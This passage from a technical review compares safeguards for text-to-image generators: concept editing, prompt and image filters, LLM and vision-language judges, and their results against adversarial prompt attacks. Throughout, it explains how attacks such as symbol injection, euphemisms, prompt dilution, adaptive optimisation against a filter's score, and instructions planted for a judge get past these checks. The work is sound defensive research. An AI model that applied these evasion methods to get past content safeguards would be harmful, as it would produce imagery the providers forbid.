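The text vectors from the earlier weight-editing example show how CALM differs from a projection. Suppose "gore", at $(1,0)$, is paired with the harmless "hospital", at $(0,1)$. "Dressing a wound", at $(0.6,0.8)$, has a margin of $0.6-0.8=-0.2$, so CALM leaves it unchanged, whereas a projection that removes the gore direction would reduce it to $(0,0.8)$. "Gore" has a margin of 1, so CALM moves it the shortest distance to the boundary. Ignoring a small safety margin, that puts it at $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway to "hospital".

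CALM makes a second correction during the first 30% of the denoising steps. It runs the denoiser on the unsafe terms of each chosen category and on their harmless counterparts, and takes the difference between the two outputs as the unsafe direction. It then subtracts the part of the prompt's direction that points the same way. This catches unsafe content that remains after the change to the text.

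Park and colleagues tested the idea separately from the rest of the method by comparing three edits that each changed 16 directions. Removing a pooled unsafe subspace damaged harmless terms most. Using the differences between paired terms did less damage, and applying those differences only in the categories that matched the prompt did the least. This is good evidence for both the pairs and the routing by category, at least for text vectors. The gain is smaller on newer generators. On FLUX.1, 43% of a set of adversarial prompts still produced nudity with CALM, compared with 72% with SAFREE and 73% with no protection.

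The result also depends on the quality of the pairs, which a language model wrote. The published lists sensibly pair "mockery" with "joke", but they also pair "abusive" with "busy". Park and colleagues describe CALM as one layer of protection and say that it works less well against prompts that an attacker has optimised, as in MMA-Diffusion, and against attackers who know its pairs and thresholds. They have not yet extended their geometric analysis to the inside of the denoiser.

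Kil and colleagues' Example-Based Spatial Guidance also replaces unsafe content with a safe alternative, but only in the affected part of the picture. The developer divides each harm into families (violence, for example, into blood, brutal acts and weapons) and supplies unsafe keywords, example images and safe alternatives for each. Guidance switches on once the prompt's direction becomes similar enough to the harm's, and stays on. The program uses attention maps to locate the regions that match each family, then subtracts that family's unsafe direction there and adds its safe one.

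Averaging the families of each harm into a single direction lowered the mean safety rate across seven harms from 74% to 68%, which supports Park and colleagues' case against pooling. Example images helped most when a prompt implied harm without naming it. Removing them lowered the safety rate for self-harm from 58% to 35%. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that users must still assemble examples and calibrate settings for every new concept, which makes their method slower to extend than a negative prompt.

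## Filtering prompts and images

External safeguards don't change the generator, so most of them work with any generator, including one whose weights the provider can't access. Early checks take little compute but use little information. A word list, for example, checks only the typed text, before there is an image for a classifier to examine.

### Word lists and text classifiers

The simplest prompt filter is a list of forbidden words. The program refuses any prompt that contains one of them. The check takes almost no time, and the refusal message can include the word that caused it.

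But a list doesn't account for context. Qi and colleagues give two harmless prompts that a list could easily block, one about bridesmaid dresses in nude tones and one about medical students practising on gunshot wounds. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, give the opposite case, "A person in a birthday suit", which describes nudity without using a word that a list would normally forbid.

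Word lists also do badly against deliberate attacks. Wang and colleagues used two attack programs to reword 100 plainly unsafe prompts for a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 protected only by a check for sensitive words. SneakyPrompt, which replaces a few words and needs only the system's responses, obtained forbidden pictures for 46 of the prompts. MMA-Diffusion, which needs a copy of the text encoder, succeeded with 75. Three people judged the pictures by majority vote.

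A text classifier is a trained network that scores the whole prompt, so the same word can count differently in different sentences. The provider sets a threshold and refuses prompts that score above it. Several large companies offer such classifiers as online services, and anyone can download others, such as NSFW-text-classifier and Detoxify. Wang and colleagues compared six classifiers on more than 33,000 prompts. The harmless prompts were COCO captions, excluding any that contained sensitive words. The unsafe ones came from I2P, 4chan, two smaller collections and five attack programs.

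| Text classifier | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless captions flagged | Unsafe prompts caught when 1% of captions are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 29.8% | 0.1% | 49.7% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 47.6% | 1.2% | 43.1% |
| AWS Comprehend | 47.0% | 7.3% | 29.8% |
| Aliyun Text Moderation | 17.4% | 0.2% | 18.0% |
| NSFW-text-classifier | 73.3% | 35.3% | 29.2% |
| Detoxify | 54.3% | 17.8% | 33.4% |

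The last column is the fairest comparison because every classifier there has the same false alarm rate. In the first column, NSFW-text-classifier catches more unsafe prompts than any other classifier, but it also flags a third of all harmless captions. It drops to fifth place when the false alarm rates are equal.

All six classifiers caught at least 82% of the 4chan prompts, which are full of abuse. On the milder part of I2P, none caught half, and OpenAI Moderation caught 2%. Wang and colleagues suggest that these classifiers have to serve many kinds of application and don't suit image prompts. The earlier comparison of toxic words with unsafe pictures showed that abusive language in a prompt is a poor predictor of an unsafe picture.

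Part of the gap, however, comes from the labels on the test prompts. Wang and colleagues count every I2P prompt as unsafe, but Chen and colleagues found that only 41% of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts were unsafe. A classifier that passes an I2P prompt may therefore be correct.

A text classifier also has no information about the image generator it is paired with. For example, Stable Diffusion produced nude images from the prompt "japanese body", and a text classifier could block them only by refusing an innocent request.

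### Language models as judges of prompts

A provider can also give the prompt and the written policy to a general language model and ask whether the request breaks the policy. The model can apply exceptions, such as one for scenes of medical care. It could then allow a nurse dressing a soldier's wound, although "soldier" and "wound" might push an ordinary classifier over its threshold. It can also read earlier messages in a conversation, and it can explain a refusal or suggest a permitted version.

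This kind of judge reads the prompt much as a person would, which is a disadvantage against some attacks. In a family of attacks that Qi and colleagues call symbol injection, the prompts are strings of odd fragments that mean little to a reader, but the text encoder turns them into vectors close to those of an explicit request. A language model can refuse every prompt that looks like nonsense, but it will then refuse some clumsy, innocent ones. A user may also write instructions to the judge into the prompt, so the provider has to test for that.

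### Classifiers on the text encoder's output

A filter that reads the text encoder's vectors can catch a prompt whose wording looks meaningless or innocent, but it cannot check what the denoiser will do with those vectors.

Latent Guard compares the encoder's output with a list of forbidden concepts. In Wang and colleagues' test, it caught 50% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 14% of the harmless captions. GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the encoder's vectors back into ordinary sentences, which makes disguised requests easier to recognise. It caught 71% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 7.8% of the harmless captions.

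Qi and colleagues got a very different result for GuardT2I. In their test, it refused 48% of COCO captions and 73% of captions from another collection, Conceptual Captions. The gap more likely comes from different GuardT2I thresholds than from the choice of captions, because both groups found that NSFW-text-classifier flagged about 35% of their COCO captions. GuardT2I's catch rates in the two tests aren't comparable either, since a filter that refuses half of all harmless prompts will miss few unsafe ones.

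#### SafeGuider

SafeGuider, from Qi and colleagues, classifies the vector of the end marker, which in CLIP covers the whole prompt. They first checked that this vector gathers the prompt's content, and found that in every prompt they examined, harmless or adversarial, the end marker attended to the other tokens more than any other token did.

They then built a small three-layer network that takes the vector's 768 numbers and returns a safety score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or less counts as unsafe. They trained it on about 80% of a dataset containing the vectors of 9,275 harmless captions, 8,585 prompts that replace explicit words with euphemisms, and 2,000 symbol injection prompts from MMA-Diffusion. The table gives the share of unsafe prompts that each filter missed.

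| Sexual prompts from | Source used to train SafeGuider | SafeGuider | GuardT2I | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| META (euphemisms) | Yes | 2.1% | 26.3% | 96.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion (symbols) | Yes | 1.1% | 17.7% | 30.3% |
| I2P | No | 5.5% | 25.5% | 91.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | No | 2.8% | 6.5% | 33.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell | No | Under 0.1% | 0.8% | 25.9% |
| P4D | No | 0.5% | 11.0% | 70.2% |

SafeGuider flagged 0.70% of the Conceptual Captions that Qi and colleagues had held out of training, and three (0.15%) of about 2,000 COCO captions.

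The highest reported attack success rate, 5.48%, is for Stable Diffusion 1.4. On FLUX.1, the rate for I2P's sexual prompts was 6.4%, compared with 65% for the unprotected model. FLUX.1 also uses the T5 encoder, so the classifier had to be retrained on T5's vectors. Alternatively, a provider can run its own copy of CLIP beside any generator and classify that copy's vectors. This works even with a closed generator, but the generator's own encoder may encode the prompt differently from CLIP.

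#### AEIOU

AEIOU, a method by Wang and colleagues, checks prompts by reading the output of every attention head in the encoder before the encoder combines these outputs. Wang and colleagues argue that the final vector is unsuitable because it mixes the harmful part of a prompt with everything else. For example, adding "naked" to "A woman stands on the beach, facing the sea" changes the final vector only slightly but changes the picture a great deal. Some heads separate violent prompts from harmless ones clearly but sexual prompts poorly, and others do the reverse.

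For each head, the developer collects the outputs for a set of unsafe prompts, with mean $\mu_m$, and a set of harmless ones, with mean $\mu_b$. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, then gives the direction that best separates the two sets:

$$u=S_w^{-1}(\mu_m-\mu_b)$$

Here $S_w$ is a matrix that measures how widely the outputs scatter within each set. (The paper's own formula for $S_w$ gives a single number, which would leave only the difference between the means, so the matrix is probably what its developers meant.) A new prompt's score is the length of its output $c$ along this direction, averaged over all $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer:

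$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\frac{\langle c^{l,h},u^{l,h}\rangle}{\lVert u^{l,h}\rVert}$$

A head with only two coordinates shows why the scatter matters. Suppose that harmless prompts average $(1,0)$ and unsafe ones $(2,1)$, and that within each set the first coordinate has four times the variance of the second. The nurse's prompt gives $(1.8,\,0.2)$. With the plain difference between the means, $(1,1)$, as the direction, the nurse's prompt scores 2, halfway between the harmless average of 1 and the unsafe average of 3. Dividing by the scatter gives less weight to a coordinate that varies widely even among harmless prompts, so the direction becomes $(0.25,\,1)$. The averages are then 0.25 and 1.5, and the nurse's prompt scores 0.65, on the harmless side. (These figures leave out the division by the length of $u$, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

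Wang and colleagues trained AEIOU on 2,000 prompts from the same pool as their test. With the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.x, it caught 98.3% of the unsafe prompts and flagged 0.85% of the captions. With T5, it caught 97.3% and flagged 1.0%. Leaving adversarial prompts out of the training data made almost no difference. When AEIOU refuses a prompt, it can show which words raised the score. Deleting those words from 100 unsafe prompts cut the number that produced forbidden pictures from 87 to 5.

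#### How far to trust these tests

Both methods look far better than general text classifiers, but the tests may overstate their accuracy. The harmless prompts are mostly photo captions, while many of the unsafe ones come from users of image generators, who often name artists, styles and art websites. A classifier could score well by recognising these writing habits. AEIOU reached 95.8% accuracy after training on five harmless and five unsafe prompts, so the two sets must differ in some simple way, which may not be harmfulness. Neither paper reports a separate false alarm rate for safety-adjacent prompts, and Wang and colleagues removed the captions most likely to cause false alarms. A provider should therefore add harmless prompts from its own users, and scenes like the nurse's, to the tests before relying on a false alarm rate below 1%.

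Each group also attacked its own filter with full knowledge of how it works. Wang and colleagues added AEIOU's score to the loss that MMA-Diffusion minimises. Once a prompt's score was just under the threshold, the attack stopped lowering it and focused on keeping the prompt close to the forbidden request. The attack succeeded on 28 of 100 prompts, compared with 75 against the word list. After the researchers added 25 successful prompts to the filter's training data and gave them extra weight, it succeeded on 6. SneakyPrompt, which had no knowledge of the encoder, never succeeded against AEIOU.

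Against SafeGuider, the strongest attack that Qi and colleagues tried produced forbidden pictures only 1.84% of the time. This low rate is not good evidence that SafeGuider is harder to beat than AEIOU. Their attack gave evasion and harmfulness fixed weights, so it kept pushing prompts towards harmlessness even after they had passed the filter. Wang and colleagues' attack did not keep doing this once a prompt had passed.

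### Rewriting the prompt

A filter can edit a prompt that fails its check instead of refusing it. SafeGuider's second stage does this by deleting tokens. It first removes each token in turn to measure how much the safety score rises, then tries combinations of deletions, keeping the six best candidates in each round for at most 25 rounds. It searches for a prompt with a safety score of at least 0.8 whose end-marker vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original's. This stage is external to the model because the user could have typed the shorter prompt.

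Rewriting flagged prompts lets more nudity through than refusing them. On I2P's sexual prompts, SafeGuider's rewriting removed 83% of the nudity that NudeNet detected in the unprotected model's pictures. If SafeGuider had refused the flagged prompts instead, only 5.5% of the prompts would have produced a picture. Some nudity probably remains partly because a model trained on sexual images can draw it from words that the classifier labels harmless. A provider can reduce this risk by also checking the finished picture.

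A language model can rewrite prompts more smoothly because it can replace words as well as delete them. Systems that already expand short prompts before generating an image could do this rewriting in the same pass. The Embedding Sanitizer, from Qiu and colleagues, changes the text vectors instead of the words. It trains on automatically generated pairs, such as "A nude person" and "A dressed person", and learns to turn the first prompt's vectors into the second's. It scores each token for harm and changes the high-scoring ones most. In "A person in a birthday suit", the token "suit" gets the high score. The altered vectors may not match any actual wording, so the method belongs with inference guidance.

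A program that rewrites prompts has no information about why the user wants the picture. If it deletes "wound" from "a nurse dressing a soldier's wound", the model may draw a nurse helping a soldier into his uniform. This is a wrongful refusal, and it is confusing because the user receives a picture without an explanation. Showing the user the rewritten prompt would at least make the change visible.

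### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

An image classifier checks only the picture, so a euphemism or a string of symbols in the prompt doesn't help an attacker if the picture is plainly forbidden. The best-known example is the safety checker for early versions of Stable Diffusion. *Add safety module functionality to readme*, Hugging Face's change to the Stable Diffusion 1.4 documentation, describes the checker as part of the model's intended use. The checker compares each picture with a fixed set of concepts. Hugging Face, which distributes the software, keeps these concepts hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

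The code is public, however. In Hugging Face's *safety checker*, CLIP's image encoder first turns the finished picture into a vector $v$. The program compares this vector with three "special care" vectors, each of which has its own threshold. If the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds the threshold, an adjustment $a$ rises from 0 to 0.01. The program then compares the picture with 17 concept vectors $e_k$, which have thresholds $\tau_k$, and blocks it if

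$$\cos(v,e_k)-\tau_k+a>0$$

for at least one of them. Suppose that a concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture's similarity to it is 0.195. The picture passes unless it also resembles a special-care concept, in which case the sum is 0.005 and the program blocks it. Resembling a special-care concept is not enough on its own to block a picture. When the program does block one, it replaces every pixel with black and suggests trying a different prompt or a different random starting point.

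According to a comment in the code, raising the adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless pictures. Boykis (2022) observed that the settings depend on human judgement and that a reader can't tell what the 17 concepts are because the file contains only numbers. The official *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the research group behind the first Stable Diffusion, lists CLIP as the parent model but has only "More information needed" under training data, test data and results.

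Evidence about the filter's accuracy comes from other researchers. Qi and colleagues found that it removed 81% of detected nudity on I2P's sexual prompts and 55% on MMA-Diffusion's. They also report that 40% of the I2P prompts got past it, but this figure overstates its errors because they counted every unblocked picture as a miss, even when the picture contained nothing explicit.

For harms other than sex, the checker removed 0% to 16% of the images that a second classifier, Q16, flagged as harmful. This is plausible, since Qiu and colleagues describe the 17 concepts as explicit. But one of the zeros is odd, because the checker blocked about half of the images from the same set of prompts. Perhaps Q16 also flags the black replacement images as harmful. Whatever the exact figure, a provider with a policy against gore should not rely on this checker.

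Researchers also report different false alarm rates. The checker blocked 0.6% of the pictures that Qi and colleagues generated from COCO captions and 2.3% of those from Conceptual Captions. Schramowski and colleagues did not use it in their evaluation because of its high false positive rate, though they considered it suitable for warning users. These findings are compatible because pictures of kitchens and buses rarely resemble nudity, whereas Schramowski and colleagues were working with provocative pictures and wanted to count only exposed genitalia as inappropriate.

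Because the checker reduces a whole picture to one vector, it can miss forbidden content in a small part of a busy scene. If the rest of the scene contributes twice as much to the vector as the forbidden part, and at a right angle to it, the similarity to the forbidden concept is 0.45 instead of 1. Qiu and colleagues mention prompt dilution, an attack that exploits this weakness by adding unrelated detail. A detector that searches the picture for particular body parts, as NudeNet does, is less exposed to it.

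According to a reply in the forum thread *SDXL Safety Checker*, Hugging Face's later software for SDXL leaves out the checker, although developers can attach the old one. It is therefore safer for anyone who takes over an open model to check the code for an image filter than to assume one is running.

### Judges that read text and pictures together

The safety checker's concepts are fixed vectors, so it can't apply a rule with an exception, but a vision-language model can because it receives written instructions with the picture. LlavaGuard takes a picture and a safety policy and returns a verdict, a category of harm and a short reason. Google's ShieldGemma 2 answers yes or no to whether a picture breaks a given rule, and the probability of "yes" can serve as a score with an adjustable threshold. General vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL can also check pictures if given a suitable rubric.

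Independent evidence on such judges is limited. Xiang and colleagues tuned the thresholds of their combination of LlavaGuard and NudeNet on 83 hand-labelled images. On those same images, it raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit ones. Kil and colleagues' Qwen3-VL judge mostly erred by flagging too much. It found 32 of the 34 images that people considered full violations, but it also gave that label to 53 others, so people agreed with only 38% of its full-violation labels. Some of those 53 were probably partial violations, which a strict provider might want to block anyway. Even so, a provider should test a judge like this against its own policy before letting it refuse images on its own.

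The judge can also receive the user's prompt. This helps with the picture of the nurse, because the prompt explains the blood. But a user could also disguise a violent scene by describing it as medical care. A careful provider would first have the judge assess the picture alone, then use the prompt only to decide doubtful cases. Harmful scenes made of harmless parts remain difficult to judge, even with both the picture and the prompt.

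### How many alarms are right

A filter's catch rate and false alarm rate don't tell a provider what share of its alarms will be right, because that also depends on how many requests are unsafe. Let $\pi$ be the share of unsafe requests, $r$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of permitted requests that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

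Suppose a service receives a million requests and 1% of them are unsafe. Its filter catches 95% of the 10,000 unsafe requests, or 9,500, but also wrongly flags 3% of the 990,000 permitted ones, or 29,700. Only 24% of the 39,200 requests it refuses are unsafe.

The provider can move the threshold or add a second check. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the unsafe requests it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the permitted ones. The threshold figures in the table are also assumptions.

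| Arrangement | Unsafe requests stopped | Permitted requests stopped | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 9,500 | 29,700 | 24% |
| Higher threshold (catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.5%) | 8,000 | 4,950 | 62% |
| Lower threshold (catches 99%, wrongly flags 10%) | 9,900 | 99,000 | 9% |
| Second check on flagged requests, block if both flag | 8,550 | 2,970 | 74% |
| Second check on passed requests, block if either flags | 9,950 | 125,730 | 7% |

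Even a mediocre second check, if it is used to confirm the first filter's alarms, clears nine tenths of the wrongly flagged requests but also lets through a tenth of the unsafe ones the filter caught. If the same check is instead run on the requests the first filter passed, it catches 450 more unsafe requests and wrongly blocks another 96,030.

These figures hold only if the second check is as accurate on requests the first has flagged as on any others, but both may fail on the same scenes. If half of the 29,700 wrongly flagged requests are for pictures like the nurse's, and the second check flags all of those, the two checks together stop 16,335 permitted requests and only 34% of their alarms are right. The second check should therefore use different evidence from the first. Examining the picture would probably help more than running a second, similar text classifier.

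About a quarter of the prompts in Wang and colleagues' test were unsafe, judging by their accuracy figures, and 98% of AEIOU's alarms were correct. At the service with 1% unsafe requests, 54% of its alarms would be correct with the same detection and false alarm rates. For GuardT2I, the figure would be 8% with the threshold that Wang and colleagues used and 26% with the higher one, which flags 1% of captions. The higher threshold would also halve the number of unsafe requests GuardT2I catches, from 7,102 to 3,492 out of 10,000. For OpenAI Moderation, 75% of alarms would be correct because it raises so few, but it would let 7,024 of the 10,000 unsafe requests through.

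Wang and colleagues chose their thresholds to give the best balance on training prompts. A provider whose users send far fewer unsafe prompts has to choose the threshold again on its own traffic. If 0.1% of requests are unsafe, only 3% of the requests the original filter flags are unsafe.

The best response to an alarm also depends on what share of alarms are correct. Refusing the prompt makes sense when most alarms are correct or the harm is very serious. When three in four are wrong, a provider might instead offer a rewritten prompt, or generate the image and let an image judge decide whether to show it. Human review is the most careful response but takes a lot of work. At 30 seconds per alarm, reviewing the original filter's 39,200 alarms takes 327 hours, while reviewing the 11,520 that remain after a confirming check takes 96 hours.

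## Testing what each safeguard lets through

A safeguard that stops nearly every forbidden picture on one set of prompts can miss almost all of them on another, so a tester needs results for three kinds of prompt: plain requests for forbidden content, adversarial prompts, and ordinary prompts that combine harmless parts into something harmful.

### Plain unsafe prompts

Chen and colleagues compared 13 internal safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4, counting three presets of Safe Latent Diffusion separately. Each safeguard had to suppress nudity, violence and horror at the same time. Methods that work from words received all 14 keywords for these categories, while methods that learn from images were trained on 600 images generated with those keywords. A visual question-answering model judged the results.

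The table gives erasure proportions. The "All themes" column covers the four plain sets (I2P, 4chan, Lexica and Template). The other columns come from a separate test on I2P, in which each method was given one theme to suppress and only one or two keywords.

| Safeguard | All themes | Nudity only | Violence only | Horror only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 92% | 94% | 95% | 82% |
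| Negative prompt | 72% | 82% | 87% | 67% |
| AdvUnlearn | 71% | 82% | 78% | 44% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58% | 68% | 84% | 61% |
| UCE | 26% | 49% | 41% | 11% |
| ESD-u | 5% | 72% | 15% | 7% |

Human annotators had found 42% of the unprotected model's images unsafe. Applying the figures for all themes to that share gives an estimated 3% of images still unsafe under the maximum preset, 12% with AdvUnlearn, 31% with UCE and 40% with ESD-u.

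ESD-u can work much better than its 5% suggests. On I2P, it removed 72% of the nude pictures when "nudity" was its only keyword, but only 6% of all unsafe pictures when it had the full list of keywords. Part of the gap arises because most of the unsafe pictures show violence or horror, which ESD-u handles badly. If it had kept its separate rates of 72% for nudity, 15% for violence and 7% for horror, it would have removed roughly 30% of the unsafe content, given how often annotators saw each theme in the I2P images.

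The remaining drop, from about 30% to 6%, probably comes from putting fourteen keywords into one edit, because the changes for different keywords can conflict. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to settings that need tuning for each concept. They ran every method with its developers' recommended settings, so the table shows results without further tuning. For a provider that only wants to suppress nudity, the 72% is the relevant figure.

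Guidance did better than most edits in this test. Even a negative prompt, which needs no training, matched AdvUnlearn, which takes hours to train. Guidance also held up better on horror, where the edits were weakest.

The overall figures depend heavily on I2P, which supplied more than half of the images, and some methods' results vary widely between prompt sets. MACE removed 67% of the unsafe images on Template but only 10% on 4chan. Template's prompts use explicit phrases, whereas many 4chan prompts describe little that a model could draw, so an edit tied to particular words has fewer words to act on. The maximum preset removed between 86% and 97% of unsafe images on all four sets.

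Chen and colleagues did not include any filters, but a rough comparison is possible for nudity. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Stable Diffusion's old safety checker removed 81% of the nudity that NudeNet detected on I2P's sexual prompts. AdvUnlearn removed 82% of the nudity on I2P when nudity was its only target. The judges and the choice of prompts differ, so the similar figures mean little in themselves, but the old filter seems to be in the same range as one of the stronger edits for nudity alone.

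### Adversarial prompts

Chen and colleagues then ran the same methods on their Ring-A-Bell prompts. The erasure proportion was 96% for Safe Latent Diffusion's maximum preset, 32% for its medium preset, 94% for AdvUnlearn, 46% for UCE and 24% for ESD-u.

These figures seem to show UCE and ESD-u doing better against adversarial prompts than against plain ones, but the edits were not the same. For Ring-A-Bell, Chen and colleagues used edits that each targeted one theme, while the 26% and 5% on plain prompts came from edits that targeted all three. A fair comparison has to keep the theme and the keywords fixed, as in this table for nudity with four keywords:

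| Safeguard | Plain prompts (I2P) | Adversarial prompts (Ring-A-Bell) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 97% | 94% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 91% | 51% |
| Negative prompt | 83% | 6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 72% | 92% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 67% | 3% |
| UCE | 65% | 49% |
| ESD-u | 64% | 44% |

The negative prompt and the medium preset did fairly well on plain prompts but failed almost completely on adversarial ones. Both apply a mild correction, which is probably too weak to counter a prompt that strongly steers the image towards nudity. UCE and ESD-u, the two edits that work from the concept's name, lost less of their effectiveness on adversarial prompts.

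AdvUnlearn removed more nudity on the adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts than on the plain I2P ones. Its training searches for prompts that defeat the edit, which should help against Ring-A-Bell. The judge may also contribute to the difference, because its questions include the keyword "seductive", so a suggestive picture of a clothed person can count as nudity. I2P probably produces more of those pictures than Ring-A-Bell.

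MACE also did well, with an overall erasure proportion of 85%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training on unsafe images, which makes it depend less on the wording of the prompt. However, its images matched everyday captions far less well than the other methods' images did, so some of its apparent successes may be failures to draw the scene at all.

#### Why rankings disagree

Park and colleagues compared CALM with other safeguards on the same generator, using NudeNet to detect nudity in the images. On the MMA-Diffusion prompts, the attack success rate was 96% for the unprotected model, 94% with Safe Latent Diffusion, 63% with ESD, 60% with SAFREE, 41% with UCE and 18% with CALM. UCE beat ESD, as it did in Chen and colleagues' adversarial test. Safe Latent Diffusion did worst of the five safeguards, although its maximum preset did best in Chen and colleagues' test.

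The choice of Safe Latent Diffusion preset explains much of this. In Park and colleagues' test, the method lowered the success rate of the Ring-A-Bell attack from 80% to 65%, an erasure proportion of 19%. On nudity prompts from the same attack, Chen and colleagues measured erasure proportions of 3% for the medium preset, 51% for the strong one and 94% for the maximum. Park and colleagues' version therefore behaves like one of the milder presets. A result for Safe Latent Diffusion is hard to interpret unless the preset is known.

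The studies also had different targets. Chen and colleagues' overall figures cover three themes, whereas Park and colleagues' three adversarial tests count only nudity. Park and colleagues' results on ViSU, a collection of prompts for 20 kinds of harm, suggest that this difference matters. On the sexual prompts, UCE let through 14% and Safe Latent Diffusion 32%. Across all 20 kinds, the order reversed, with UCE letting through 25% and Safe Latent Diffusion 18%. The second comparison used just 200 images per method and a different judge, but it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that guidance handles a broad policy better than UCE does.

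The studies also judge images differently, since NudeNet detects exposed body parts and the question-answering model assesses the whole picture. Their results for ESD still agree when put on the same scale. Park and colleagues' fall from 80% to 46% on Ring-A-Bell is an erasure proportion of 43%, and Chen and colleagues report 44% for ESD-u on nudity. For UCE, the same conversion gives 86% for Park and colleagues, compared with 49% for Chen and colleagues, and neither the theme nor the attack can explain the difference.

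Results can differ even when the generator, attack and detector have the same names. Farashah and colleagues, who developed TEA, also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 with NudeNet. The table gives attack success rates, with a dash where a group did not test the method.

| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, Park and colleagues | Ring-A-Bell, Farashah and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion, Park and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion, Farashah and colleagues |
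|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 65% | 97% | 94% | 87% |
| SAFREE | 28% | 77% | 60% | 41% |
| ESD | 46% | 26% | 63% | 46% |
| UCE | 11% | 22% | 41% | 76% |
| CALM | 8% | – | 18% | – |
| AdvUnlearn | – | 1% | – | 2% |
| TEA | – | 0% | – | 1% |

On MMA-Diffusion, UCE is clearly better than ESD and SAFREE in one study and clearly worse in the other. The groups probably configured the safeguards differently. A more sensitive detector can't explain the reversal, because it would raise all three rates, and UCE's rate rises from one study to the other while the other two fall. On Ring-A-Bell, the groups probably also used different prompts, since Park and colleagues' rates fit a set of 79 prompts and Farashah and colleagues' fit a set of 107.

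Figures for different methods therefore can't be safely compared across studies. CALM's 18% is the lowest rate among the methods that Park and colleagues compared, but they did not test AdvUnlearn or TEA, which both edit the text encoder and let through almost nothing in Farashah and colleagues' tests. These results don't show that CALM is the strongest defence available, but it needs no training, so it may still suit a provider that changes its policy often.

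Combining guidance methods also gives uneven results. When Park and colleagues added Safety-Guided Flow to Safe Latent Diffusion, the attack success rate on MMA-Diffusion fell from 94% to 43%, but adding it to SAFREE lowered the rate only from 60% to 58%. On Ring-A-Bell, adding CASG, which corrects for one harm category at a time, lowered the rate for Safe Latent Diffusion from 65% to 48% but raised it for SAFREE from 28% to 72%. SAFREE may depend on removing terms from several categories at once, so limiting it to one category could take away most of its protection.

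#### Attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from a fixed set of prompts, prepared once and used to test every safeguard. A real attacker can see that a prompt has failed and change it.

Farashah and colleagues tested GLoCE, an edit that adds small switchable modules to the denoiser, and found an average attack success rate of only 3% on three fixed sets. UnlearnDiff, an attack that they ran with full access to the protected model, succeeded 38% of the time against GLoCE and 4% against TEA. Filters can also do well on fixed sets but worse against a targeted attack, as the attack aimed at AEIOU showed.

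Full access is realistic when a model has open weights. Users of a hosted service have less information, but they can keep trying. In either case, a high attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts is good evidence that a safeguard is weak, while a low rate shows only that the safeguard stops those prompts. A provider should also have someone attack the finished system with the same access as its users.

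### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models

All 13 results from Chen and colleagues are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. Park and colleagues tested three guidance methods against the Ring-A-Bell attack on four more recent generators as well. The table gives attack success rates.

| Generator | No safeguard | Safe Latent Diffusion | SAFREE | CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 80% | 65% | 28% | 8% |
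| SDXL | 70% | 71% | 30% | 24% |
| OmniGen2 | 62% | 56% | 33% | 19% |
| SANA1.5 | 39% | 38% | 28% | 16% |
| FLUX.1 | 73% | 65% | 72% | 43% |

CALM had the lowest rate of successful attacks on every generator, so its lead over the other two methods carried over to the newer models. But it protected those models less, cutting successful attacks by 41% to 69%, compared with 90% on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

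SAFREE did worst on FLUX.1, where it lowered the rate from 0.73 to 0.72. If the set again had 79 prompts, as the rates suggest, the difference is one prompt. SAFREE still altered the pictures, since their CLIP score fell from 0.311 to 0.261, but it did not remove the nudity. This may be because SAFREE changes the text vectors before they enter the denoiser, and FLUX.1 keeps updating them afterwards.

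Edits to the text encoder are also less effective on newer models. Farashah and colleagues compared TEA with DES, another method that retrains the text encoder. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, MMA-Diffusion attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time against TEA and 1.5% against DES. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the rates rose to 5% for TEA and 18% for DES. A developer who had seen only the Stable Diffusion 1.4 results would have had no reason to choose TEA for its effectiveness.

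Without safeguards, MMA-Diffusion prompts succeeded 93% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 43% of the time on version 3.5. The newer model isn't necessarily safer, because the prompts were probably designed for the older model's text encoder, and version 3.5 uses additional encoders. Prompts designed for version 3.5 might succeed more often. If so, the rates measured with safeguards are also too low.

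Results from 2022 models are still useful for deciding what to try. On all five of Park and colleagues' generators, Safe Latent Diffusion was weak at a mild setting and CALM was better than SAFREE. But a provider using FLUX.1 has to measure rates again on its own generator, because the 92% for the maximum preset, like any other rate from Stable Diffusion 1.4, may not apply. These tests provide no direct evidence about FLUX.2 or the autoregressive generators built into chat systems.

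### Inputs other than text

In some systems, users can supply more than text. They can upload a picture to edit, or personalise the model with a vector learned from sample pictures. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested whether erased concepts come back through such inputs. They erased ten everyday classes of object, such as airplanes and dogs, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, an edit that includes adversarial training. They then used an object detector to count the pictures in which the erased object appeared.

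| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 18% | 15% |
| Adversarial text | 67% | 37% | 15% |
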